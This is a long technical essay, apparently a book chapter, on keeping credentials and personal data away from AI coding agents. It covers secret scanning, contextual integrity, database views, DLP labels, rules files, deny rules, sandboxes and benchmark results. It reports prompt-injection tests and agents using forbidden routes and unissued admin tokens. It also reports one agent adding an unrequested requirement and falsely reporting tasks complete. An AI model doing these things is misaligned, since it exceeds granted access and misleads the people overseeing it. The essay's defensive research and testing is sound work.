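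Direct measurements are scarce. In *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering*, Gore (2026) describes 23 security tests, nine of which concerned harmful or sensitive content. He put realistic dummy credentials in several files of different types, including `.env` and `.txt`, and hid malicious instructions in others. He ran the tests on Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and on Codex with GPT-5.5, first with their default protections and then with a commercial content filter added.

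Each test scored one point for a pass and half a point for a mixed result, such as when an agent ignored a malicious instruction but repeated it on screen. Claude Code scored 66.7% on the nine tests and Codex 61.1%. The filter reacted in only one test and changed neither score.

The scores combine credential tests with prompt injection tests, so they do not measure how often a model recognised a secret. There are also so few tests that one changed result can move a score by 11 points. Gore designed the tests to check whether a control worked at all, not to measure its detection rate, and the filter did badly even by that standard. It also mistook another security tool for a prompt injection, which disrupted that tool's work. Gore left the filter out of the harness he built.

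One of his observations suggests that a model's judgement may be inconsistent. In a test of his own harness, which had no content filter, the agent became more cautious after reading instructions for a security scanner and identified an attack before retrieving the malicious text. It did not do this again in similar tests. A model may likewise label the same file differently on different days, whereas a fixed pattern always produces the same result. Text in the file can also mislead a model, such as a sentence claiming that all the file's passwords are fake.

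### Checking before the model reads

A more basic limitation of using a hosted model as a classifier is that the provider receives a file's contents before the model can classify them. The assistant that told NordLayer's customer it had leaked secrets classified them correctly, but only after sending them. A hosted model's judgement can still prevent the agent from publishing or using a credential, but not from reading it.

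The check has to run on the user's machine to prevent the read. The harness can scan a file before passing it on, but scanning the output of every tool before adding it to the context is better because it also covers environment variables, database results and anything a shell command prints. If the agent in the frontend example prints the whole kubeconfig, the harness can replace the production token with a placeholder and leave the cluster's address visible.

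Demir and colleagues note that their scan could miss credentials that are encoded, encrypted or split into fragments. An agent could accidentally split a key by reading a long file in several parts. False alarms can also cause damage. If a filter hides a harmless identifier, the agent may misdiagnose the problem, and if the agent edits a redacted file and saves it, the placeholder may overwrite the real value.

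A language model can still help classify files if it runs on the user's own hardware. Alternatively, the harness can send a hosted model only a file's key names, without the values. Those would be enough for the model to recognise an `.env` file full of passwords, but not to find a password inside a command or a paragraph of notes.

The filter also has to cover every route by which data leaves the machine. Spence's *nopeek* describes a local program that keeps secrets out of Claude Code's context. The agent has to call the program, and Spence warns that Claude won't know to do so unless the user tells it. A filter built into the harness would not depend on the model calling it, but the harness may also send data by routes the filter doesn't cover. Sonar's *your secrets are leaking to ai coding agents* describes how a researcher found xAI's Grok Build uploading developers' entire repositories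 to cloud storage. A dummy key and a database password from an `.env` file appeared unredacted in the traffic. Scanning tool output would not have stopped that upload, because the files did not have to pass through a tool call.

In the cases Apiiro found, scanning the allow rule when it was saved would often have been too late to stop the model from reading the password, because the model had usually written the command with the password in it. The scan would still have happened before anyone could publish the file containing the rule.

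## Personal data, whose sensitivity depends on the recipient

A saved command can also contain a customer's name and address, which a secret scanner would ignore. Personal data turns up in mail, support tickets, order tables, logs and screenshots, so a list of sensitive folders would miss most of it. Pattern matching can find an email address, but not a sentence like "she is back from the clinic on Tuesday". Almost nobody should receive a production password, but a courier needs a customer's address to deliver a parcel. A harness therefore has to check who will receive an address before it lets an agent pass it on.

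### What the law counts as personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person" (quoted in Utrecht University's *What is personal data?*). A person is identifiable if someone can single them out directly or indirectly, for example through a name, an identification number, location data, an online identifier, or facts about their physical, genetic, economic or social identity. An order number is therefore personal data for a shop that can look up who placed the order.

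The GDPR gives extra protection to *special categories*. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *GDPR Article 9* lists them as data that reveals racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership, along with genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. Organisations may process this data only if an exception applies, such as explicit consent or the provision of health care.

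The special categories don't rank data by harm. They exclude home addresses and card numbers, so a team that gave high labels only to special-category data would label the shop's customer export too low.

### Harmless fields that identify someone together

The word "indirectly" in the definition covers people who have not been named. Helen Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, retells a story by the legal scholar Ruth Gavison. A priest mentions at a party that the first person who confessed to him admitted to a murder. Another guest says that he was the first person to confess to this priest. Anyone who hears both remarks can identify the guest as the murderer, which would be impossible from either remark alone.

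Database fields combine in the same way. Suppose the shop has 20,000 customers and removes their names from a table, but leaves each customer's postcode, birth year and purchases. If the customers are spread evenly over 400 postcodes and 50 birth years, the average number who share a given postcode and birth year is

20,000 / (400 × 50) = 1

If one customer in 50 has bought a shower seat, the expected number of other customers who match all three details is about 0.02. A neighbour who knows the buyer's age and saw the parcel arrive could probably find the right row and read the buyer's other orders. Real customers are spread unevenly, so some would be harder to pick out and others easier.

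Purchases can also reveal special category data without stating it. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that retrieves a list of purchases it doesn't need and infers a pregnancy from them.

Replacing each name with a code is called *pseudonymisation*, and whoever keeps the key can reverse it. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) concerned pseudonymised comments by former shareholders and creditors of a failed bank, which an EU agency sent to the auditing company Deloitte. The court held that pseudonymised data is not always personal data for everyone, because pseudonymisation may prevent a recipient from identifying anyone. The agency still had to tell people where their comments would go. The court assessed that duty from the agency's position when it collected the data, regardless of whether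 Deloitte could identify anyone.

On this reasoning, if a shop replaces customers' names before sending orders to a hosted model, the orders may not be personal data for the provider, though they still are for the shop. A name left in a free-text note could identify the customer to the provider as well.

### One diagnosis, three recipients

Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of *contextual integrity* makes the recipient part of the definition of privacy. It defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information rather than as secrecy. A flow is appropriate if it follows the norms of its social setting, such as health care, work or family. A patient's symptoms have to reach the doctor, for example, so a rule that hid them from everyone would not protect the patient.

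Nissenbaum describes each information flow by five parameters: the *subject* (the person the information is about), the *sender*, the *recipient*, the *information type* and the *transmission principle*. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information passes, such as consent, confidentiality or a legal duty.

Suppose Dana, the operator, has epilepsy, and her calendar contains an entry for a check-up. Her agent could confirm the appointment with the doctor's office, tell her employer why she will be away, or, if the calendar program crashes on the entry, copy it into a public bug report.

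| Parameter | Doctor's office | Employer | Bug report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Dana, as a patient | Dana, as an employee | Dana, as a user of the program |
| Sender | Her agent | Her agent | Her agent |
| Recipient | Clinic staff | Her manager | Anyone on the internet |
| Information type | Diagnosis | Diagnosis | Diagnosis |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, for treatment | Notice of absence, without her consent to say more | Publication without her consent |
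| Appropriate? | Yes | Usually not | No |

The manager needs to know only when Dana will be away. If Dana wants to stop working night shifts because of her epilepsy and tells the agent to explain why, her consent changes the transmission principle, and it becomes appropriate for the agent to tell her employer about the epilepsy. The calendar program's maintainers need an entry that makes the program crash, and an invented one with the same punctuation would probably work.

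A sensitivity label on the calendar can't distinguish these cases. A deny rule would stop the agent from confirming the appointment, and an allow rule would let it read the entry and then publish it. The harness can identify the recipient only when the agent tries to send something, so it needs to check personal data at that point as well as before the read.

Nissenbaum also explains why the norm against telling employers matters to people other than Dana. Patients who fear that their employers will find out may lie to their doctors or avoid them, which puts their own health and other people's at risk. Concern for other people's health can also favor sharing data against a patient's wishes, for instance when health officials need reports of an infectious disease.

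### Can anyone write the norms down?

People disagree about privacy norms, and a long-standing norm may exist only because it suits powerful people. Nissenbaum accepts that critics may call her trust in established norms naive, but replies that she gives these norms only a presumption in their favour. An analyst then weighs the interests of those affected, ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting, and may reject the norm.

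That procedure might settle an argument between people, but it is too slow for a harness, which has to apply a rule in milliseconds. More practically, Nissenbaum replies that a closed setting limits the possible values of each parameter. A hospital has a fixed set of roles and record types, and US privacy rules for health and financial data already specify all five parameters. The shop could write about a dozen rules for its support staff, courier, payment company and accountant, and have the harness ask the operator about everything else.

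The five parameters of contextual integrity may not be enough. Anupam Datta, who worked with Nissenbaum on formalising the theory, argued for adding the *use* of the information, and Nissenbaum has become increasingly persuaded. For an agent, this would distinguish a provider that processes a support ticket only to answer it from one that also trains a model on it.

Researchers who test agents have to decide which flows are wrong before they can count leaks. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to judge each item from three points of view: strict about privacy, pragmatic and unconcerned. It kept an item only if disclosure was judged inappropriate from all three. This removes many contested cases, but three judgements from one model may agree more often than judgements from three people would. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared its labels for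 workplace information with human judgements and found 82.5% to 95.0% agreement, even though the cases were written to be clear.

### Finding personal data in text

A customer writes to the shop: "Maria Keller, maria@example.com. The shower seat cracked. I'm at dialysis until four, so leave the new one with the man at number 14."

Pattern matching can find email addresses, phone numbers and payment card numbers. The last digit of a card number is calculated from the others, so a program can reject about nine in ten random numbers of the right length by checking that digit.

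*Named-entity recognition* uses a model trained to mark the names of people, places and organisations in ordinary text. It can run on the shop's own computers. It would probably find Maria Keller but miss the neighbour, whose name doesn't appear, and it might mistake a chair called "Oscar" for a customer.

A language model could flag dialysis as revealing an illness and "the man at number 14" as identifying a particular person. But if the model is hosted, the provider receives the ticket before it is classified, as with credentials. Personal details are common in support tickets, so the base-rate problem that affects secret scanners is milder here.

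None of these methods can determine who should receive a detail. The courier needs the house number but not the reason Maria is out.

### A database agent that never sees a name

Software can *mask* a name it has found by replacing it with a marker such as `[NAME]`. Because every name gets the same marker, an agent can't tell whether two complaints came from one person. *Tokenisation* replaces each name with its own code and stores the key where the agent can't reach it. These codes are unrelated to login tokens.

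With structured data, the shop can avoid detection altogether by leaving out whole columns and rows. Suppose a support manager wants to send vouchers to customers in the northern region who have had two late orders this month. The agent has to count orders per customer, but it doesn't need names. The database administrator can create a *view*, a stored query that the agent uses like a table:

```sql
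CREATE VIEW late_orders_north AS
SELECT customer_code, order_id, order_date
FROM orders
WHERE region = 'north' AND days_late > 0;

GRANT SELECT ON late_orders_north TO support_agent;
```

The `SELECT` line restricts the columns, leaving out names, addresses and notes. The `WHERE` line restricts the rows to late orders from one region. The work then takes three steps:

1. The agent logs in as `support_agent`, an account with no rights to the `orders` table itself.
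2. It counts this month's rows for each code and finds two customers with two late orders, C-4821 and C-7730.
3. It passes these codes and the text of the voucher to a mail program, which looks up the addresses and sends the messages without returning them to the agent.

The view also limits what an agent receives when it requests more data than it needs. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, a narrow database request returned the two laboratory values the task required, while a request for all fields also returned the patient's national identity number and home address. With the shop's view, an agent that requests every column receives only the three columns in the view.

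A view has limits too. If the agent needs the notes column, the shop has to rely on detection again. If the manager asks about Maria Keller by name, the harness has to replace the name with her code before the question reaches the model. If the agent can count customers by postcode and birth year, a count of one singles out an individual. The administrator can suppress counts below, say, five, but subtracting one larger count from another can still reveal a small one.

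### How much agents read and pass on

Without such restrictions, the agent has to choose what to read and what to send. Zhang and colleagues measured what agents read. Studies by Fu and colleagues, Guo and colleagues, and Goel and Gurevych (*Capable but Careless*, 2026) measured what agents sent. All four studies used invented data.

| Study | Tasks | Agents | What counts | Share of tasks affected |
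|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 1,182 | 10 | The agent receives personal data it doesn't need | 6.8% to 52.0% |
| Fu and colleagues | 125 | 9 | The agent discloses sensitive workplace information | 15.8% to 50.9% |
| Goel and Gurevych | 117 | 15 | The agent includes something unsuitable for the recipient | 13.7% to 98.3% |
| Guo and colleagues | 936 | 12 | Protected information reaches a prohibited recipient | 32.5% to 94.4% |

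In Zhang and colleagues' tests, an agent could complete every task without the unneeded data, and nobody tried to trick it. Claude Sonnet 4 read unneeded data most often, and the small model Llama 3.2 3B least often, partly because it completed only 54% of its tasks. GPT-5.1 received unneeded data in only 20.6% of its tasks, yet it completed 85.7% of them, nearly as many as Claude Sonnet 4's 86.5%. All ten models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

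Goel and Gurevych gave agents access to a user's messages, calendar, to-do list and other applications. In one task, the user asks the agent to send Nora a status update with the remaining items on a to-do list. Claude Opus 4.7 sent her all 12, including items about a plumber and a vet. It was the most careful model in the main test, leaking in 13.7% of tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked in 98.3% and included all the required information in 96.6%. GPT-5.4 leaked in only 18.8%, partly because it declined 41.9% of the tasks. It leaked in about a third of those it attempted.

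Guo and colleagues tested newer models and found that Claude Opus 5 leaked in 32.5% of tasks under Claude Code and 43.6% under another harness, OpenClaw, so leakage can depend on the harness as well as the model. Over five attempts at each task, Opus 5 under Claude Code leaked at least once in 46.0% of tasks.

Averaged over the 12 agents, 84.7% of protected personal preferences and 76.5% of booking details leaked, compared with 29.4% of US social security numbers and 17.1% of credit card details. Agents are better at withholding data that looks sensitive on its own than data that only particular recipients shouldn't see.

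In Fu and colleagues' workplace tests, GPT-5 disclosed something sensitive in 36% of reports to superiors, 24% of messages to subordinates and 17% of messages to people outside the company. The models seem to be somewhat cautious with outsiders and too ready to treat managers as entitled to know everything.

These rates don't estimate how often agents leak in ordinary work. Goel and Gurevych searched for tasks that made other models leak, and they advise readers to use the rates only to compare agents. Guo and colleagues reworded the instructions to invite oversharing, for example by asking for a self-contained briefing, and then kept only tasks on which GPT-5.6 Sol had leaked. That selection could also distort comparisons between agents, because it favours tasks that expose one model's weaknesses.

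### Instructions, filters and final checks

*AgentDAM* (2025), a test of agents that use websites, reports that models' answers to direct questions about privacy can overstate how well they protect it in practice.

Instructions can reduce unnecessary reading and disclosure, but by very different amounts. Zhang and colleagues told five models to avoid unneeded data, and each model still read such data more than half as often as before. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate fell from 48.2% to 36.5%. Goel and Gurevych reduced disclosure more by telling three models to identify the recipient, and what would be appropriate for that person, before writing. Leaks fell from 51.7% to 16.2% of attempted tasks, and the agents included the required information more often. The improvement may not come from thinking about the recipient, because two other instructions worked about as well, including one that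 told the agent to read only the necessary fields.

Goel and Gurevych also tried a filter, a separate model that removed sensitive details from each message before the agent sent it. Leaks across all tasks fell from 37.7% to 10.2%, but the share of messages with all the required information fell from 63.3% to 22.5%. The filter had no information about the task, so it couldn't identify which details the recipient needed.

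Restricting the agent can lead it to search elsewhere. *GapLeak* (2026) describes web agents that lack information they need and turn to sources they have no permission to use. Misleading guidance on a website then causes them to disclose what they have collected. Instructions to use only the minimum information reduced this, but the agents also completed fewer tasks. A check just before submission prevented most of the remaining unauthorised disclosure without further reducing task success. The shop in the voucher example should therefore make sure the view contains everything the agent needs.

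### Confidentiality labels in workplace software

Workplace software lets people mark an email or document with a label such as "Confidential". In Microsoft 365, an administrator can write a *data loss prevention* (DLP) rule that stops the Copilot assistant from using items with a given label. Companies also use DLP rules to stop personal data from leaving the company by email.

*Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information*, an administrator's account reposted on a Telkom University site, shows how a confidentiality label should work. The administrator sent a message about an invented "Project Bunny", labelled it confidential, and asked Copilot about the project. Copilot answered that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the content. This protected the text but still revealed that a message about the project existed. Microsoft has since described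 a standard notice for users when an organisation's policy has restricted some content.

A DLP rule should withhold content before the model receives it, so unlike a warning that the model reads, it doesn't depend on the model's restraint. Zhang and colleagues put confidentiality warnings inside some of their sensitive records, then questioned the agents after each task. Five of the ten agents disclosed protected information at least three percentage points more often in these cases than in the others, and three disclosed it less often by at least that margin. The cases differed in other ways, so the warnings may not have caused the extra disclosures, but they didn't provide reliable protection.

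The protection that labels and DLP rules give depends on Microsoft's code. In early 2026, Copilot Chat summarised emails that had a confidential label and a DLP rule to protect them. Microsoft acknowledged in notice CW1226324, quoted by Windows Central, that Copilot had "incorrectly processed" the messages. Computing's *Microsoft Copilot bug led to confidential emails being summarised* reports that the problem came to light on 21 January, and that Microsoft blamed an error in its code and began deploying a fix in early February. The error affected the Drafts and Sent Items folders but not inboxes, though TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* points out that sent mail can include the incoming messages it replies to.

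These were users' own folders, so the person who saw a summary could probably open the original email. The failure was that Copilot processed text the company had decided to keep from it. The administrator behind the Project Bunny test worked in one of the affected organisations and had not noticed the problem at first. Regularly asking Copilot about a labelled message in each mail folder could have revealed it sooner.

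## Enforcing a denial: instructions, permission rules and sandboxes

The emails that Copilot summarised were labelled correctly, but the code that should have acted on the label was faulty. A team using a coding agent can act on a label in three ways: tell the model not to open the file, give the harness a rule that refuses the tool call, or have the operating system block any process from opening the file.

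The example kubeconfig illustrates how instructions, permission rules and sandboxes differ. The operator has asked why the frontend keeps restarting on the development cluster. The agent decides to look up the cluster's address in `~/.kube/config`, which also holds the production token. It could read the file through the harness's file tool, a shell command or an external tool server.

### Asking the model to refrain

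Many harnesses load a *rules file*, such as `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, from the project folder into the model's context. A team can write "do not open kubeconfig files" in it. Such instructions apply to all three routes, because the model chooses every tool call. They can also express conditions that a list of paths cannot, such as "use production only when I ask". But they work only if the model complies, and the programs that the agent starts never receive them.

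*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested a 278-word rules file on Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model. The agents worked on small programming projects with no rules file, with the rules file, or with a neutral file of similar length that contained no checkable rules. Dhuri published the hypotheses and analysis code before the first run, and turned off the agents' permission prompts to measure the effect of the file alone.

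All the agents except Gemini CLI also faced four temptations:

- A service refuses a request, but an older route marked "do not use" would accept it.
- The agent's token doesn't work, but a more powerful one is in a file the task doesn't need, and the documentation describes a destructive administrator command.
- Text that the agent has to read tells it to send its token to another address.
- A project file recommends an invented software package.

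For these runs, the rules file had one extra rule about the temptation in question. In the first three cases, the agents sent requests to a mock service through a *gate*, a filter that used no model and that blocked and logged forbidden requests.

With the gate in place, the agents sent a forbidden request in 5 of 90 runs, three without a rules file and two with one. All five were OpenCode runs, and the gate blocked every forbidden request. A difference of one run is no evidence for or against the rules file.

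Dhuri had planned to repeat these runs without the gate, but an error in the run script omitted the repeats. The study therefore can't show how often the rules file alone would have kept an agent from crossing a boundary. The only runs without a gate used the neutral file, and forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of those 45. Each condition also had 15 runs per temptation, fewer than the 20 that Dhuri required for a verdict.

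OpenCode used the more powerful token in all five runs without a file and in four of five with the neutral file. When the rules file said never to use a credential that the agent had not been given for the task, OpenCode tried to use one in only one run of five, and the gate stopped it. In that run, the agent sent seven requests to the forbidden route, one of them with an administrator token from a backup file. The rule probably influenced this agent, although five runs are few and Dhuri compared many other outcomes.

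None of the temptations tested whether an agent would open a forbidden file, so an instruction about kubeconfigs could work better or worse than the tested instructions did. Dhuri did record one unplanned read of credentials. The test program had left API keys for four companies in every agent's environment, and one OpenCode run printed all four keys when it listed its environment variables.

Instructions can also interfere with the work. One line of the rules file required a unique key for any operation a client might retry, so that repeating a request has no second effect. Codex CLI added this requirement where the task hadn't asked for it, and its score on Dhuri's hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. In 11 of its 36 steps with the file, it reported the task complete although fewer than half of these tests passed. The other three agents interpreted the line differently, and their scores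 moved by less than 2.5 points. An agent might interpret "do not open kubeconfig files" just as strictly and refuse to run kubectl.

Joshi's experience with a different problem also suggests that instructions don't always change a model's behavior. A small model kept writing its closing message twice. In ten runs with each wording, Joshi found that telling the model not to repeat itself didn't make the duplicates less frequent. A rule in the display code removed them.

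### An ignore file that Claude Code ignored

Some users assumed that a file called `.claudeignore` would keep Claude Code away from secrets, just as Git skips files listed in `.gitignore`, but the file had no effect.

The Register's *Claude Code ignores ignore rules meant to block secrets* (2026) describes a January test in which reporters put sample secrets in an `.env` file, listed that file in `.claudeignore`, and asked Claude Code to read it. Claude Code read the file, even though Claude had recommended `.claudeignore` when the reporters asked how to prevent this. Listing the file in `.gitignore` didn't help either. Claude Code printed the secrets and added a reminder to keep the file out of version control.

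The agent was doing what the reporters had asked when it read the file, and nothing in the harness acted on `.claudeignore` to stop it. Anthropic now says in its documentation that the file has no effect and tells users to move its entries into deny rules, which did block the read in The Register's test. Docker's `.agentsignore` does work, because Docker's harness checks it. A team can find out whether its own harness enforces an ignore file by repeating the reporters' test with a dummy secret.

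### A deny rule in Claude Code

To protect the kubeconfig, the operator can put a deny rule in a Claude Code settings file:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny": [
      "Read(~/.kube/**)",
      "Read(*.env)",
      "Read(!sample.env)"
    ]
  }
}
```

The first rule covers the kubeconfig. The other two block every file whose name ends in `.env` except `sample.env`. The exception is a deny rule that starts with `!`. An allow rule wouldn't work here because Claude Code checks deny rules first. The exception must come after the rule it modifies, in the same settings file, and it can't unblock a file in a folder that another rule blocks entirely.

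If the model calls the file tool with the path `../../.kube/config`, Claude Code resolves the path, finds that it matches the first rule, and refuses to return the contents. The harness makes this decision, so nothing in a prompt or rules file can change it. If the path goes through a symbolic link, Anthropic says a deny rule applies when either the link or its target matches, while an allow rule applies only when both match.

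If the agent tries `cat ~/.kube/config` in the shell instead, Claude Code recognises `cat` as a command that prints a file and applies the same rule. Claude Code treats `cat` as read-only, so without the rule the command would normally run with no prompt. The rule doesn't cover commands that search a folder without naming the file, or programs that open files themselves. This means kubectl can still use the kubeconfig, but a project's test script can read it too.

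A `Read` rule also doesn't control which files an external tool server opens, but the operator can deny the whole server or individual tools by name.

Anthropic widened the coverage of file rules several times in 2026. The Register had tested version 2.1.12, and later versions added these checks:

| Version | What the file rules began to cover |
|---|---|
| 2.1.228 | Creating or overwriting a file at a path that a `Read` rule denies |
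| 2.1.257 | Files that a shell command receives through input redirection |
| 2.1.268 | The real location of a folder that a rule names through a link |
| 2.1.269 | Files that the `tee` command writes |
| 2.1.290 | Pasted image paths, and names in folder listings that the user attaches |

A team using an older version therefore gets less protection from the same settings file. Even for the current version, Anthropic describes applying `Read` rules to search tools as a "best-effort attempt".

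A mistake in path syntax can also leave a file unprotected. In a Claude Code rule, a path with one leading slash is relative to a folder associated with the settings file, and an absolute path needs two slashes. A deny rule for `Read(/secrets/**)` in a user's personal settings therefore protects `~/.claude/secrets`, not the project's `secrets` folder.

In Claude Code, a denial in any settings file overrides permission in any other, and users can't override rules in settings that an administrator manages. However, *mods*, which are extensions that can answer permission checks, can approve a call that a deny rule refuses if the machine has no managed settings and no Team or Enterprise login. Joshi's card on precedence requires that no later layer can turn a refusal into permission, and Claude Code doesn't meet this requirement when such a mod is installed.

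Anthropic also offers a setting that makes the file tools refuse every read outside the working folders. Like an allowlist, it protects the kubeconfig without a rule for that specific file.

### Limits that the operating system enforces

Programs open files through the *kernel*, the core of the operating system. A sandbox attaches limits to a process, and the kernel applies them to each request the process makes. Any processes it starts inherit the same limits. A sandbox that denies access to a kubeconfig therefore blocks the read whether the file's name appears in the command itself or in a test script the command runs.

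*Landlock* is a Linux feature that lets a process give up access permanently. The process gives the kernel a list of folders and the operations it will need in each, and the kernel refuses everything else that the policy covers. Landlock rules have traditionally only granted access, so they suit a policy that lists the project and a few system folders, but make it awkward to permit the project while hiding one `.env` file inside it.

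*bubblewrap*, also for Linux, starts a command with a private view of the file system that contains only the folders the harness puts there. Each folder can be read-only or writable. If the harness leaves out `~/.kube` or covers it with an empty folder, the command can't find the kubeconfig there. Claude Code uses bubblewrap on Linux and on WSL2, the Linux environment within Windows. On these systems, Anthropic also offers an optional filter that blocks certain local sockets, which programs on the same machine use to communicate. Commands reach ssh-agent through such a socket, so the filter can keep them from using its keys.

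On macOS, Claude Code uses Apple's *Seatbelt* sandbox. A Seatbelt profile lists operations, such as reading and writing, and the paths where the kernel should permit or refuse them. Unlike a plain Landlock policy, a profile can permit access to a folder but refuse access to one file inside it. Codex CLI also uses Seatbelt. According to the documentation site Mintlify, Codex generates a profile at run time and applies it with Apple's `sandbox-exec` program.

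The protection also depends on which processes are inside the sandbox. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands and their child processes. Anthropic advises running all of Claude Code in a container or in its separate sandbox program to cover the file tools and local tool servers too.

| Control | Harness's file tool | Shell command and programs it starts | External tool server |
|---|---|---|---|
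| Instruction | Depends on the model | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |
| `Read` deny rule | Refuses the read | Refuses if Claude Code recognises the file in the command | Not covered |
| Sandbox around shell commands | Not covered | Refuses if the policy restricts reading | Not covered |
| Sandbox around the whole harness | Refuses if the policy restricts reading | Refuses if the policy restricts reading | Covers local servers but not remote ones |

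Claude Code's sandbox barely restricts reading by default. It also replaces the approval prompt for most shell commands, so an operator who turns it on and changes nothing else sees fewer prompts without protecting the kubeconfig.

Anthropic says that Claude Code merges paths from permission rules into the sandbox's configuration, so with the sandbox on, a `Read(~/.kube/**)` deny rule should also apply to programs that commands start. But the University of Vermont warns that a read restriction in the sandbox settings doesn't apply to the file tool. It also notes that permission to read overrides a denial in those settings, which is the reverse of how permission rules work. The university recommends an administrator-managed deny rule for any path that Claude should never touch.

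### What OpenShell and Codex CLI let an agent read

OpenShell, NVIDIA's allowlist sandbox, uses Landlock to block every path that its policy doesn't list. NVIDIA says the default policy leaves out credential folders in the user's home directory, so nobody has to configure protection for SSH keys. By the same logic, `~/.kube` is blocked unless someone adds it to the policy. The file policy is fixed when the sandbox starts, so an agent can't loosen it, but an operator who forgot to list a folder has to create a new sandbox.

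NVIDIA goes further and says that an agent cannot get around the policy, even by trying to escape from a container. This is a vendor's promotional claim, and a kernel flaw or an overly permissive policy could still expose the file.

Codex CLI's `workspace-write` setting mainly restricts writes. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes reads as "broadly allowed" in this mode, so an agent can't change the kubeconfig in the home directory but can read the production token in it. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that commands in this mode have no network access by default, which prevents them from sending the token to an outside server. If the model is hosted, the token still reaches the model provider when the agent reads it.

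Newer versions of Codex CLI can also restrict reading. An example in OpenAI's *Permissions* lets the agent read the minimal system paths that common developer tools need, lets it write in the project, and denies every file whose name ends in `.env`. The agent can't read a kubeconfig in the home directory because it is outside the allowed paths. Codex CLI can therefore have much the same policy as OpenShell, but someone has to choose it. *Codex Permission Profiles*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, introduced these permission profiles in beta as a replacement for the coarser sandbox modes.

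*Codex CLI Filesystem Security* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a requirements file in which a company's administrator lists paths that Codex must not read. Users can't weaken the list, and when it is present, Codex runs only in a mode that keeps its sandbox on. Vaughan's example protects SSH, AWS and GitHub credentials but omits `~/.kube`, so a Kubernetes team would have to add it.

### What a path rule cannot express

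A sandbox that identifies files by path stops protecting a secret, such as a kubeconfig, if the file is moved to a path its rules don't cover. Joshi deals with this on card P3, which covers sandboxes that apply a profile to each command.

For each denied path, the card requires the profile to block reading and also to prevent commands from creating, renaming or removing the path or any of its parent folders, even if the path doesn't exist yet. Otherwise, the protected file could end up under a name that no rule covers. The profile must also never put a link's target in an allow rule, because a step meant to make the sandbox stricter could then give access to the file the link points to.

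An agent can gain some kinds of access without opening the protected path, for example by reading the file through a hard link or logging in with ssh-agent. A command in the sandbox may also change a file that a program outside the sandbox will act on later. For example, if an agent adds a helper program to a kubeconfig, that program could run with the operator's full rights the next time the operator uses kubectl. A policy for kubeconfigs should therefore restrict writing even where it has to permit reading.

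Joshi marks all three requirements on the card as "Believed", which in his scheme is weaker than "Tested". He checked parts of them in a real sandbox but did not test the corresponding checklist item when he assessed his harness. The card is best treated as a list of cases to try against a particular sandbox.

The kernel also can't distinguish reads by their purpose. It applies the same rule whether kubectl opens the kubeconfig to log in to the development cluster or a script opens it to copy out the production token. A profile could allow kubectl and block the script, but the agent could still use kubectl to do something the operator didn't want.

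### Path restriction in HarnessSecurity-Bench

*HarnessSecurity-Bench* measures whether controls in real harnesses stop attacks. Zhu and colleagues first looked for ten security mechanisms in each of 40 harnesses. Of the 400 combinations, they confirmed that the mechanism existed in 205 and was absent in 83, and couldn't settle the other 112. In 109 of the 205, the user had to turn the mechanism on.

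They then tested nine mechanisms in six harnesses, all using the model GLM-5.2, with 2,500 trials on 23 programming tasks. They hid harmful steps in material the agent would encounter and usually presented them as a normal part of the job. Separate programs checked how much of the legitimate task and how much of the attack the agent had carried out. The rates below are shares of these checks, so one trial can count several times.

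The four path restriction tasks asked the agent to run closing or activation steps that wrote or deleted files outside the permitted folders. With the restriction on, the attack success rate fell from 95.0% to 46.9% in the four harnesses where the researchers could compare both settings. That average doesn't describe any of them:

| Harness | Attack success, restriction off | Attack success, restriction on |
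|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | 100% | 0% |
| gptme | 90.0% | 0% |
| Claude Code | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Qwen Code | 92.5% | 90.0% |
| Gemini CLI | No setting to turn it off | 95.0% |
| GitHub Copilot | No setting to turn it off | 90.0% |

The restriction stopped every attack in two harnesses and almost none in the other four. Codex CLI used its `workspace-write` sandbox, which also restricts the helper programs that carried out the attacks. A restriction that covers only the harness's own file tools would not stop such a program. This may explain why most attacks still succeeded in the other four harnesses, and it fits Li and colleagues' earlier finding that a write refused by the file tool succeeded through the shell. Claude Code also has an operating system sandbox, but the tested setting probably didn't use it, since the attack success rate didn't change.

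These attacks all changed or deleted files, so Codex CLI's score of 0% doesn't show whether it would keep an agent from reading a kubeconfig. In the tested mode, Codex CLI generally wouldn't block such a read.

The restriction had little effect on legitimate work. The share of task checks that passed rose from 81.6% to 81.9%, or five more checks out of 1,440. Zhu and colleagues had designed the tasks so that the agent could finish them inside the permitted folders. The restriction could interfere more with a project that depends on files elsewhere.

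Network isolation stopped attacks more consistently but disrupted legitimate work much more. It cut attack success from 57.1% to 0.8%, while the share of task checks that passed fell from 90.9% to 66.4%. Of the 162 lost checks, 161 involved steps that needed the network. In one task, Claude Code could no longer download a software package from its registry. The attack relied on installing that package to send data out, so blocking the download also stopped the attack.

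Those figures come from only two tasks, both of which needed the network, and the attacks differed from those behind the path restriction results, so they can't show which control is better in general. An allowlist that permits only the package registry might have preserved more of the work.

Blocking reads of the kubeconfig keeps its token out of the agent's context, while network isolation limits where a command can send a token it has already read. Anthropic argues that a sandbox needs both file and network limits, because without file limits a hijacked agent could change the system to escape the sandbox and regain network access.

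Rules that match commands did better in the benchmark than their known gaps might suggest. In four harnesses, a denylist of commands cut attack success from 41.7% to 1.3%. One attack told the agent to copy a signing key into a report. Blocking the copy also helped the legitimate task, because a report containing the key was invalid.

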